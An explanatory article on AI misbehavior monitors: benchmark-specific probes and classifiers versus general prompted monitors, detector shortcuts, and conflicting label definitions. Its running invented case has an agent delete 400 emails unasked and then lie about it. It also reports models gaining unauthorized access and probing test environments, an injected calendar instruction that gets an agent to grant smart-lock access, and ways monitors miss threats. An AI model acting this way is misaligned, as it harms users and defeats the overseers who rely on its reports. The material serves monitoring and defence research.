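# Benchmark-specific detectors versus a single general monitor for AI misbehavior

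## What is the difference between a benchmark-specific detector and a general monitor?

Companies that deploy AI systems want to know when those systems lie, help someone do harm, or take harmful actions on their own. People cannot read all the traffic, so developers use a second system, called a monitor, to read most of it. The monitor takes in the AI's inputs, outputs, actions or internal computations and returns a score for misbehavior. A high score may block an action, end a session or alert a person.

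A benchmark-specific detector is a classifier trained on a single dataset, or on a single kind of misbehavior, to catch similar cases. (A benchmark is a collection of examples, already labeled good or bad, that researchers use to compare methods.) A general monitor is a single detector meant to catch many kinds of misbehavior, including kinds absent from its training data. There are also several compromises between the two.

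An invented case can help compare benchmark-specific detectors with a general monitor. A user asks an agent, a language model that can operate software, to find the invoices in her inbox and add up the totals. The agent finds the inbox cluttered, deletes four hundred emails, and reports the sum. When she asks where her mail has gone, it replies that it has deleted nothing. The deletion is plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and an agent that then issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies.

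### What a monitor reads

A monitor may read text: the user's request, the agent's replies, and often its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It may read actions, the commands the agent sends to other software. Or it may read activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. In the email case, the commands show the deletion. The denial looks like an ordinary sentence, and only someone who has also seen the commands can tell that it is false. Researchers who work on activations hope that these numbers differ when the model asserts something it represents as untrue.

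Giving a monitor more input does not always make it better. Anthropic's feature passes only the user's messages and the agent's commands to its monitor and removes the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a bad action. Such a monitor could stop the deletion, but it would miss the denial because the denial is in the prose that was removed.

Three kinds of monitor are in common use, and the one that takes the least compute to run is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To train one, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give a language model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. They record the activations at one layer for each word-piece of the statement except the last five, which they leave out so that the probe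 cannot simply detect whether the statement turns out to be true. They average these activations and fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to predict which instruction the model received. The probe should then respond to an intention to deceive, whatever the topic.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labeled examples. Researchers call it a guardrail model when it labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the traditional version never receives the policy that the human labelers applied. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

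Developers create a prompted monitor by giving an ordinary language model a transcript and written instructions that state the rule, then asking for a verdict. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) instruct the model to look for discrepancies between what the user requested, what the agent did and what it reported. The model either answers with a single token, 1 or 0, or reasons at length and then states a score from 0 to 100. For single-token answers, the score is the probability the model assigns to 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

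### From one detector per dataset to one for everything

The narrowest design is one detector per dataset. Martin and Roger use a collection of about 4,000 transcripts in which agents either complete a task faithfully or also complete a side task that nobody requested. A classifier trained only on a set of coding transcripts like these learns the distinction as it appears there. It can also succeed through shortcuts, which are features that predict the label inside one dataset but have nothing to do with misbehavior. Whether it would flag the deleted emails therefore depends on how much of what it learned concerns unrequested action and how much concerns code. Detecting the denial would require a second detector, trained on a dataset of lies.

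A builder can instead organize the data by type of threat, training one detector on destructive actions in mailboxes, file systems and databases, and another on false statements. The builder has to judge how narrowly to define each type. Natarajan and colleagues took sixteen types of deception from an existing taxonomy, including the bluff, the exaggeration and the overt lie, and had a language model write a pair of instructions for each. Under that scheme, the overt-lie probe is the right one for the agent's denial. The concealment probe would have been the right one if the agent had only left the deletion out of its report.

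Running every specialist on every transcript costs money, and their false alarms add up. A router is a model that decides which specialists should examine an input. It might send any transcript with mailbox commands to the detector for destructive actions, which would catch the deletion. But if it classifies the last exchange as routine customer support and doesn't run the lie detector, the denial goes unexamined, no matter how good that detector is.

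Pooled training replaces specialized detectors with one monitor trained on many kinds of misbehavior. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 153,581 training samples and fine-tuned a small open model to label each one as misbehavior or benign. The samples cover violations of safety rules and permissions, sycophancy (going along with a cue or an opinion against the evidence), and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole to look successful without doing the task). For comparison, the researchers also trained on single subcategories. Pooling is meant to teach the model what different kinds of misbehavior have in common, so that it can recognize, for example, an agent wrongly deleting emails even if its training data included no mailbox. Pooling also assumes that the merged datasets agree about what counts as misbehavior, which they often do not.

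A prompted monitor doesn't need an example of a deleted email either, because its instructions already cover the case. Martin and Roger's prompt lists as warning signs actions that nobody requested and final replies that omit what the agent did, and the denial is little more than a worse form of the second. Changing what the monitor looks for only requires editing a paragraph of the prompt. Their paper is mainly about a hybrid approach, which fine-tunes one model on several classification tasks, each with its own written definition, in the hope that the model gets better at applying definitions it has not seen before.

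An anomaly detector learns only from normal behavior, here perhaps some thousands of ordinary sessions with the email assistant, and flags whatever departs from it. It uses no definition of misbehavior. It would flag four hundred deletions in a session about invoices, but it would also flag them if the user had asked for a purge. It might miss a short, courteous denial that looks like any other closing message.

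Benchmark-specific detectors are accurate on a known threat and usually cheap to run. OpenAI says traditional classifiers perform well, with low latency and operating cost. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own model that reasons from a written policy. But someone has to gather thousands of labeled examples for each threat and retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

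A general monitor can cover threats for which nobody has collected data, including misbehavior that no one has thought of yet. Many kinds of agent misbehavior lack such data. When Anthropic wanted real cases of its coding agent exceeding what users had authorized, it ended up with 52. For each case, the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice and label it. Fifty-two cases are enough for a rough test but far too few to train a specialized detector in the traditional way.

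Whether a general monitor can work therefore depends largely on whether different misbehaviors have something in common that one detector can pick up. Acting beyond what the user authorized may well be a single kind of misbehavior, recognizable in a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. But deception may be several kinds, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. They recommend that an organization decide which kinds it fears and deploy probes to match.

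### Scores, thresholds and test sets

To compare designs one needs a measure. Suppose a monitor has scored ten transcripts from email agents, four of them bad and six harmless.

| What the agent did | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted 400 emails unasked, then denied it | Bad | 0.95 |
| Sent a customer list to an outside address unasked | Bad | 0.80 |
| Deleted 400 emails because the user asked | Harmless | 0.75 |
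| Switched off the activity log unasked | Bad | 0.70 |
| Unsubscribed the user from newsletters, as asked | Harmless | 0.40 |
| Claimed to have read an attachment it never opened | Bad | 0.30 |
| Moved invoices to a folder, as asked | Harmless | 0.25 |
| Drafted a reply | Harmless | 0.20 |
| Found a flight confirmation | Harmless | 0.10 |
| Listed tomorrow's meetings | Harmless | 0.05 |

Someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. At 0.5, the monitor flags four transcripts, three of them bad. Its recall, the share of bad cases that it catches, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. Raising it to 0.78 eliminates the false positives but reduces recall to 50%. Some researchers report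 the miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Four bad and six harmless transcripts make 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring bad transcripts score above all six harmless ones, the third scores above five, and the last above four. That makes 21 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals this share of pairs.

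Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a monitor is usable only at the far left of that curve, where false alarms are rare. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its coding agent and missed 17% of the 52 dangerous ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block 4,000 of a million harmless actions, compared with about 167,000 for the toy monitor at a threshold of 0.5. For this reason, Martin and Roger switch to a version of AUROC for strong classifiers that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

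These figures also depend on where the test cases came from. An in-distribution test, which draws them from the same source as the training data, shows a benchmark-specific detector at its best. In one such test, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different source than the training data. The difference may be small, such as the same misbehavior in a different email program, or large, such as a kind of misbehavior absent from the training data. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers train the detector on all their datasets but one and score it on the one they left out. A general monitor has to be judged on out-of-distribution tests because it is meant to catch cases that its builders did not have.

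### What developers use in 2026

Developers use both designs. Martin and Roger report that developers typically deploy either prompted models or models fine-tuned for that single task to guard against people seeking help with, for example, a bioweapon. Developers typically rely on prompted models to guard against dangerous actions by the AI itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a single misalignment monitor that reads all of a conversation's inputs and outputs, along with the agent's commands and chain of thought. It is meant to detect when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. One of the card's two examples is a destructive change that nobody requested, so the deleted emails fall within the monitor's scope. The monitor extends the approach of OpenAI's internal monitor, which Martin and Roger classify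 as prompted. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs at the same time as the agent, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI uses narrower systems for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches one of these fields. If it does, they pass it to a specially trained reasoning model, which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI also runs classifiers on activations for higher-risk uses, and trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

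Anthropic also combines narrow and broad monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrow classifier that the company built after incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The classifier detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it fires, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. Other classifiers screen the inputs and outputs of released models for prohibited cyber activity, and broader automated monitoring covers most of the company's internal use of agents.

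Auto mode is a prompted monitor. Its instructions are a fixed template with three slots where users can specify what counts as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The default has more than twenty blocking rules, including one against mass deletion of cloud storage. Rules can't list every harmful action, so the template also includes the general principle that anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

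## Why can a detector be near-perfect on its own benchmark and fail on the next?

Suppose a researcher wants to train a detector for attacks on an email assistant. She collects 10,000 messages that try to hijack such an assistant and 10,000 harmless messages from the Enron corpus, a public archive of one company's business email. The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to attacks. For example, Enron's staff wrote about gas contracts and forwarded one another's mail. The detector can therefore label messages correctly by recognizing their source, and it can learn to recognize a forwarding header much more easily than malicious intent.

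Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on most of the messages from two collections, one of attacks and one of harmless Enron emails, and tests it on the rest. The forwarding header found in the Enron emails separates the two collections as well in the test as it did in training, so the score is nearly perfect. The classifier starts to fail when an attacker forwards a message, or when a harmless message comes from a company other than Enron.

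The forwarding header is a shortcut, and real datasets contain cruder ones. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to talk an assistant into revealing a password. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a version in which the same opening paragraph precedes each of the roughly 10,000 attempts and tells the assistant that its secret password is LIGHTHOUSE. A probe that recognizes this paragraph can label the whole dataset correctly regardless of what the user asks, but it would also flag someone who asked the same assistant for a recipe.

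### Earlier work on images and text

The problem is older than language models. In 2011, computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros proposed "Name That Dataset", an experiment in which a classifier predicts which research dataset an image came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, the classifier would do little better than chance. Even simple classifiers did much better, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports the same experiment on three larger and more diverse datasets, where a modern network identified the source of 84.7% of images, compared with 33% expected by chance. Researchers now use the test to measure bias in many kinds of data, including brain scans.

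A recognizable source does harm only when it predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a model's decisions may then come to depend entirely on one predictive feature, even if that feature is an artifact of the dataset. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays but relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way researchers had gathered the training data, which made shortcuts almost inevitable.

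A model can also identify a text's source from the text itself. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a small language model told six sources of training text apart with 98.25% accuracy, though the task was easier because one source was computer code and another was Wikipedia. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) sets a harder task, with seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. From the users' words alone, a probe identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. On three of the collections, accuracy reached 94.2% when the probe also had the chatbots' replies, which most monitors read too.

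### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin's paper, published in February 2026, measures how this affects detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some malicious prompts ask directly for harmful help. Others are jailbreaks, which use role-play or similar tricks to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which plant instructions in an email, a document or a tool's output for an agent to read. Others try to extract hidden information, such as the Mosscap password. The harmless prompts include the Enron emails and several sets of everyday requests to chatbots. For testing, Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both.

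The detectors are probes. For the main results, Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the 4,096 activations at its final layer for the last token of the user's message. Fomin then fitted a logistic regression to these activations to predict whether the prompt was malicious.

Fomin scored these probes in two ways. The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts and splits them into five parts. A probe is trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, and this is repeated until each part has been used for testing. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains a probe on 16 of the 17 datasets and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Machine learning researchers had long tested image and text classifiers by leaving out a whole domain. Fomin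 applied the method to prompt-attack detectors, leaving out one dataset at a time, and measured the difference between the two sets of scores.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn and all the resulting predictions were ranked together. This means it ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in cross-validation and 88 with datasets left out. On Google's larger Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC fell by about as much, from 0.999 to 0.920. On two of Alibaba's small Qwen models, it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models.

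Testing on held-out examples from the same datasets did not reveal that the detector could fail on a new one. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Fomin compared the probe's accuracy on each test set with its accuracy when trained without that dataset, and the two differed by 1 to 25 points.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy when left out of training |
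|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The difference in the Enron row is large enough to matter in practice. A probe trained on Enron emails flagged fewer than 1% of new ones, but without that training it flagged about one in six.

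The cross-validation score doesn't show which new datasets a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of plainly harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when it had not been trained on them. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 99% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

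The gap also appears in datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts, not only in those with a single label, where identifying the source gives the answer. Fomin found a weighted average gap of 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, after excluding a sixth that is 95% attacks. This gap could arise because the attacks and harmless prompts in a mixed dataset may come from different sources and so differ in style, as Enron does from Mosscap. Some of the loss may also arise because datasets can define attacks differently.

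Most of the drop in accuracy comes from switching datasets within a familiar category of attack, rather than from meeting a new category. When Fomin left out whole categories, such as every injection dataset, overall accuracy fell only 2.6 points further than when a single dataset was left out. Harmful requests were the exception, with accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench dropping from 71% to 45% when both were missing from training.

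### The same gap in other collections

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts with five probe designs, three of which read the user's whole message instead of a single word-piece. The simplest probe again scored 0.998 in cross-validation. On left-out datasets, the five designs had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. Results depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the probe design. All five probes flagged more than 97% of APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools over several turns. This may be because nearly all the long tool-using conversations in the other datasets were attacks.

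That replication shares an author with the original, but Sim and Park (2026) provide an independent one in *Geometry-Lite*. They used seven safety benchmarks and nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941 when all seven benchmarks contributed to training, but 0.842 on a benchmark left out of training. The losses were again uneven, with an AUROC of 0.975 on one left-out benchmark and about 0.75 on two others.

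### Measuring how far a feature depends on one dataset

These gaps show that something fails to transfer, but not what. To find out, Fomin needed features that a person could interpret, and got them from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only about 47 are active at any one word-piece. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn to see how the weights changed.

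Let w_j be the weight of feature j when all datasets are present, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

It is the smallest fraction of its original weight that the feature keeps when any one dataset is removed. For example, an invented feature is active when a prompt contains a line starting with "Subject:". Its weight in the full classifier is 2.0, which pushes the score toward "malicious".

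| Dataset left out | Weight of the feature | Fraction of original weight |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Mosscap | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Enron | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| LLMail (attacks written as emails) | 0.3 | 0.15 |

If these were all the datasets, retention would be 0.15, the lowest figure in the last column. The subject line predicted an attack almost entirely because LLMail was in the training data. Without Enron the weight rises, because Enron supplied harmless emails with subject lines. By contrast, a feature that responds to phrases like "ignore your previous instructions" would have a retention of 0.8 if its weight were 1.5 and never fell below 1.2. A feature whose weight changes sign has negative retention.

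Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. The safer conclusion is that some of the detector's most important features rely on a single dataset, without specifying a share.

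Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from harmless prompts. The other six are harder to spot. They were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so a builder who checked only that ratio would have kept them. One of the six lost 97% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

Retention can mislabel a genuine feature as a shortcut when only one dataset contains the behavior it detects. If only one dataset contains password theft, for example, a feature that responds to requests for passwords will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though a detector of password theft should use it. Mosscap contributed six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset, and retention alone doesn't show whether they respond to the theft or to the opening paragraph about LIGHTHOUSE. Fomin did check the classification against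 other measures and found, for example, that shortcut features were less consistent in how often they were active across datasets. But the same would be true of a genuine feature of a rare attack.

There is more direct evidence that information about an example's source is available to detectors. Fomin trained a classifier on the same features to identify which of the 18 sources each example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. With raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

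### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven machine learning methods for making classifiers ignore where their data came from, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training: penalize representations from which a second classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projection: delete the 16 directions that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
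| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give malicious and harmless prompts equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the attempted fixes comes close to closing the eight-point gap. The four reweighting schemes do nothing because they only change how much each dataset counts, and within each dataset made up entirely of attacks, the dataset's characteristic style still predicts the label perfectly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on one dataset by 13 points but lowered it on another by 9, and its results varied from run to run. Fomin acknowledges that better settings may exist.

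The failure of projection is the most informative result. A probe treats a set of 4,096 activations as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and scores it by how far it lies along one direction. Fomin found the 16 directions that the classifier for a prompt's source relied on most, and removed them from the activations to erase that information. The attack detector then did 1.75 points worse on unfamiliar datasets. It should have done better if a prompt's source and its malice lay along separate directions, because it would have lost only its shortcuts. Removing 16 random directions instead changed the result by only 0.02 points on average across ten trials, so the drop depended on which directions were removed.

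The deleted directions must therefore have carried something that the attack detector needed. Fomin found that 9.2% of the detector's weight lay within them, against the 0.4% expected by chance. The effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on LLMail and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. The loss on InjecAgent may have occurred because all of its attacks arrive in the output of a software tool. This makes the dataset easy to recognize, but the presence of an instruction in a tool's output, where no instruction belongs, is also a large part of what makes it an injection. If the shortcut and the evidence are the same feature, deleting the shortcut also deletes the evidence. Fomin makes a weaker claim, that the result is consistent with an overlap between the two signals but does not prove that they are causally entangled.

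A less finely tuned detector might help, but it is at best a partial remedy. In a fitted probe, an algorithm adjusts thousands of weights to separate the training examples as sharply as possible. A class-mean probe simply uses the direction between the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts. Sim and Park built both kinds from all of a model's layers. With every benchmark in training, the fitted probe scored 0.954 and the class-mean probe 0.911. On left-out benchmarks, both averaged 0.889, though the class-mean probe did better on some of the harder ones. The fitted probe's score fell three times as much, which makes sense if its original advantage came partly from shortcuts. Fomin tested a related method, which measures a prompt's distance from the average attack and the average harmless prompt, and found it 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression on left-out datasets.

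### Do shortcuts cause the failures?

Fomin reports that deleting all 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to the remaining features carrying much the same information, which is plausible because there are many ways to recognize a dataset. But the result would look the same if the 14 features had never mattered much, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

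To tell whether a detector relies on a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected shortcut while keeping the meaning fixed, or change the meaning while keeping the shortcut fixed, as several groups have done. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but on HarmBench they caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training set. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original sets, so a detector could succeed on them without any understanding of harm.

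Their next experiment bears on causes. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became a question about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When the language model changed only the phrasing of these harmless versions, so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

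Commercial and open guardrail models that read plain text have similar weaknesses. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. A detector from ProtectAI flagged 54% of these prompts, compared with 14% of ordinary harmless ones. When the researchers removed the suspicious words, it flagged 24%. A detector from Deepset flagged about 87% of the prompts with or without those words.

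Position can be another shortcut. Li and colleagues also studied language models that developers had trained to resist injections, using examples in which the attack tends to come late in the prompt. When they gave one such model pairs of harmless exam questions, one after the other, it refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found the same cue in probes that monitor agents. These probes are meant to detect when an agent has just read an injection. Researchers usually train them on runs that contain an attack, labeling the moment after the injection as positive and the other moments as negative. But the injections come at predictable points and make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far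 and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 without using the words of the conversation or any activations.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, still well above chance, so the probes had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a worse case from an agent that works from screenshots. Its probe scored 0.998 on the standard test but 0.489, slightly below chance, at telling real injections from a scrambled control.

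Together, these experiments leave little doubt that shortcuts cause errors in safety detectors, but it is still unknown how many of Fomin's eight points are due to shortcuts.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can reveal a faulty detector, but a detector can also pass by using a shortcut that all the datasets share. Kale and Vishwanath tested their seven-number detector on applications absent from training, and the AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.96. The injections came at similar points in every application, so leaving one out did not remove the cue. DeGrave and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about X-rays, where good results on outside data do not guarantee that a system relies on signs of the disease.

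### What merging datasets changes

Training on more datasets, in the hope that the quirks of each will matter less, did not solve the problem in Fomin's test. Every probe had trained on 16 datasets at once and still lost eight points or more on the seventeenth.

Pooling datasets does not by itself remove shortcuts, because the merged detector can learn to recognize each source separately. For example, it can learn that the paragraph about LIGHTHOUSE means attack and that a forwarding header means harmless. This takes little capacity when the sources are as easy to identify as Fomin's. The result is nominally a general monitor but works like a set of benchmark-specific detectors, and its score for a prompt from a new source will depend partly on which old source the prompt resembles. Using many datasets doesn't seem to fix this, since the gap with David and colleagues' 29 datasets was at least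 as large as Fomin's.

Training data that breaks the link between source and label does help. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training set and left the classifier unchanged. In applications the probe was trained on, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on new clean twins and from 95% to 11% on new look-alikes. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

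Adding harmless look-alikes to the training set helps mostly with the cases the builder foresaw. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that had no look-alikes in the training set, the improved probe still flagged 49% of the notices. In unfamiliar applications its false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier without the extra data. The builder of a general monitor would have to write matched harmless examples for every kind of misbehavior in the training set, and cannot write them for kinds that nobody has thought of.

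## What happens when datasets disagree about what counts as misbehavior?

A detector trained on data with every shortcut removed could still fail on another dataset, whose labelers may have followed a different rule. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails without permission, which is unsafe under rules for agents but may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content or a cyberattack. The same transcript could therefore be labeled bad in one dataset and harmless in another without either label being a mistake.

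A label-definition mismatch occurs when two datasets define misbehavior differently, so the same example would get a different label in each. Better annotators can't fix this, because the more carefully they follow their instructions, the more reliably the two sets of labels will differ.

### How definitions differ

Many of the clearest examples come from research on hate speech, where numerous groups have built datasets and published their definitions. Two datasets sometimes use the same word for different things. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the meaning of "aggression" in HatEval and TRAC, two collections of social media posts that each have a label for it. HatEval uses the label only within hate speech against women or immigrants, while TRAC uses it for any aggressive text, including politely worded attacks. A vicious insult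 about a stranger's driving is therefore aggressive in TRAC but not in HatEval.

Datasets also use different names for what may be the same thing. Waseem and Hovy's dataset of tweets has a category for sexism, and another from the AMI Evalita competition has one for misogyny. Fortuna and colleagues merged the two because they found no clear distinction between them in the literature. But *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) matched Waseem and Hovy's sexism category with posts against women and posts against LGBT people in a third dataset. So whether an attack on gay men belongs in the category depends on which paper's matching is used, even though Wanner worked on both.

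Definitions can agree on the central cases and still differ in scope. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) gives the example "white men are trash". This sentence can count as hate speech in the HateXplain dataset, which lists men, white people and heterosexuals among its target groups. It is out of scope in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS), whose guidelines explicitly exclude attacks on those groups.

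Other pairs of datasets differ in how bad something has to be to count as misbehavior. Under Waseem and Hovy's guidelines, a tweet is hateful if it uses a sexist or racist slur. Davidson and colleagues told the annotators of a similar dataset that no word, however offensive, was enough by itself to make a tweet hateful. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) compare these instructions in their review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. A third dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, has an eight-level scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and users convert its scores into labels with a threshold.

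Any threshold on a severity scale has to fall between two neighboring levels, where people find it hardest to agree. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) introduces a safety dataset of images and text with five levels of severity. When people compared two examples from the same level, they judged them equally risky only 67.6% of the time. When the levels differed, most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighboring levels.

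Datasets also differ in whether annotators judge the user's request, the model's reply or the agent's action. In one case from R-Judge, a dataset of agent transcripts, a user asks for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone named Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. The action is harmful even though the request is harmless. When a model refuses a harmful request, only the request would be labeled harmful. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some public safety datasets don't include the models' responses, so nobody can use them to train or test a system that judges replies.

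Finally, definitions differ in whether intent matters. Yin and Zubiaga note that "abusive" language implies an intention to harm and "offensive" language doesn't. But when Founta and colleagues let ordinary annotators choose between the two labels, the annotators used them so similarly that the researchers merged them. Intent is a bigger problem in defining lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false, but its rules for the automated judge include "do NOT infer intent" and count a claim that conflicts with the available evidence as a lie. The rules also exempt honest mistakes and define omission as deliberately leaving something out, and it is hard to see how a judge could apply either clause without inferring intent.

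### Why one detector cannot satisfy two definitions

Suppose datasets A and B contain the same inputs, but their labels differ on a share d of them. A detector that receives only the input gives the same answer for both datasets, so it must be wrong on one of them wherever the labels differ. Its error rates on A and B therefore add up to at least d. If the datasets count equally, its average error rate is at least d/2.

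If d = 20%, the datasets disagree about 200 of every 1,000 transcripts. The best possible detector labels the other 800 correctly but still has to choose a label for each of the 200.

| Answer on the 200 disputed transcripts | Error on A | Error on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow A | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Follow A on 100 and B on 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always follow B | 20% | 0% | 10% |

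More data won't lower the average, and neither will a larger model, because the limit comes from the labels.

When one dataset is larger, the pooled score can hide the disagreement. Suppose A supplies 90% of the training examples, B supplies 10%, and their definitions of misbehavior conflict on a fifth of B's examples. A detector that always follows A's definition is then wrong on 20% of B but only 2% of the pool.

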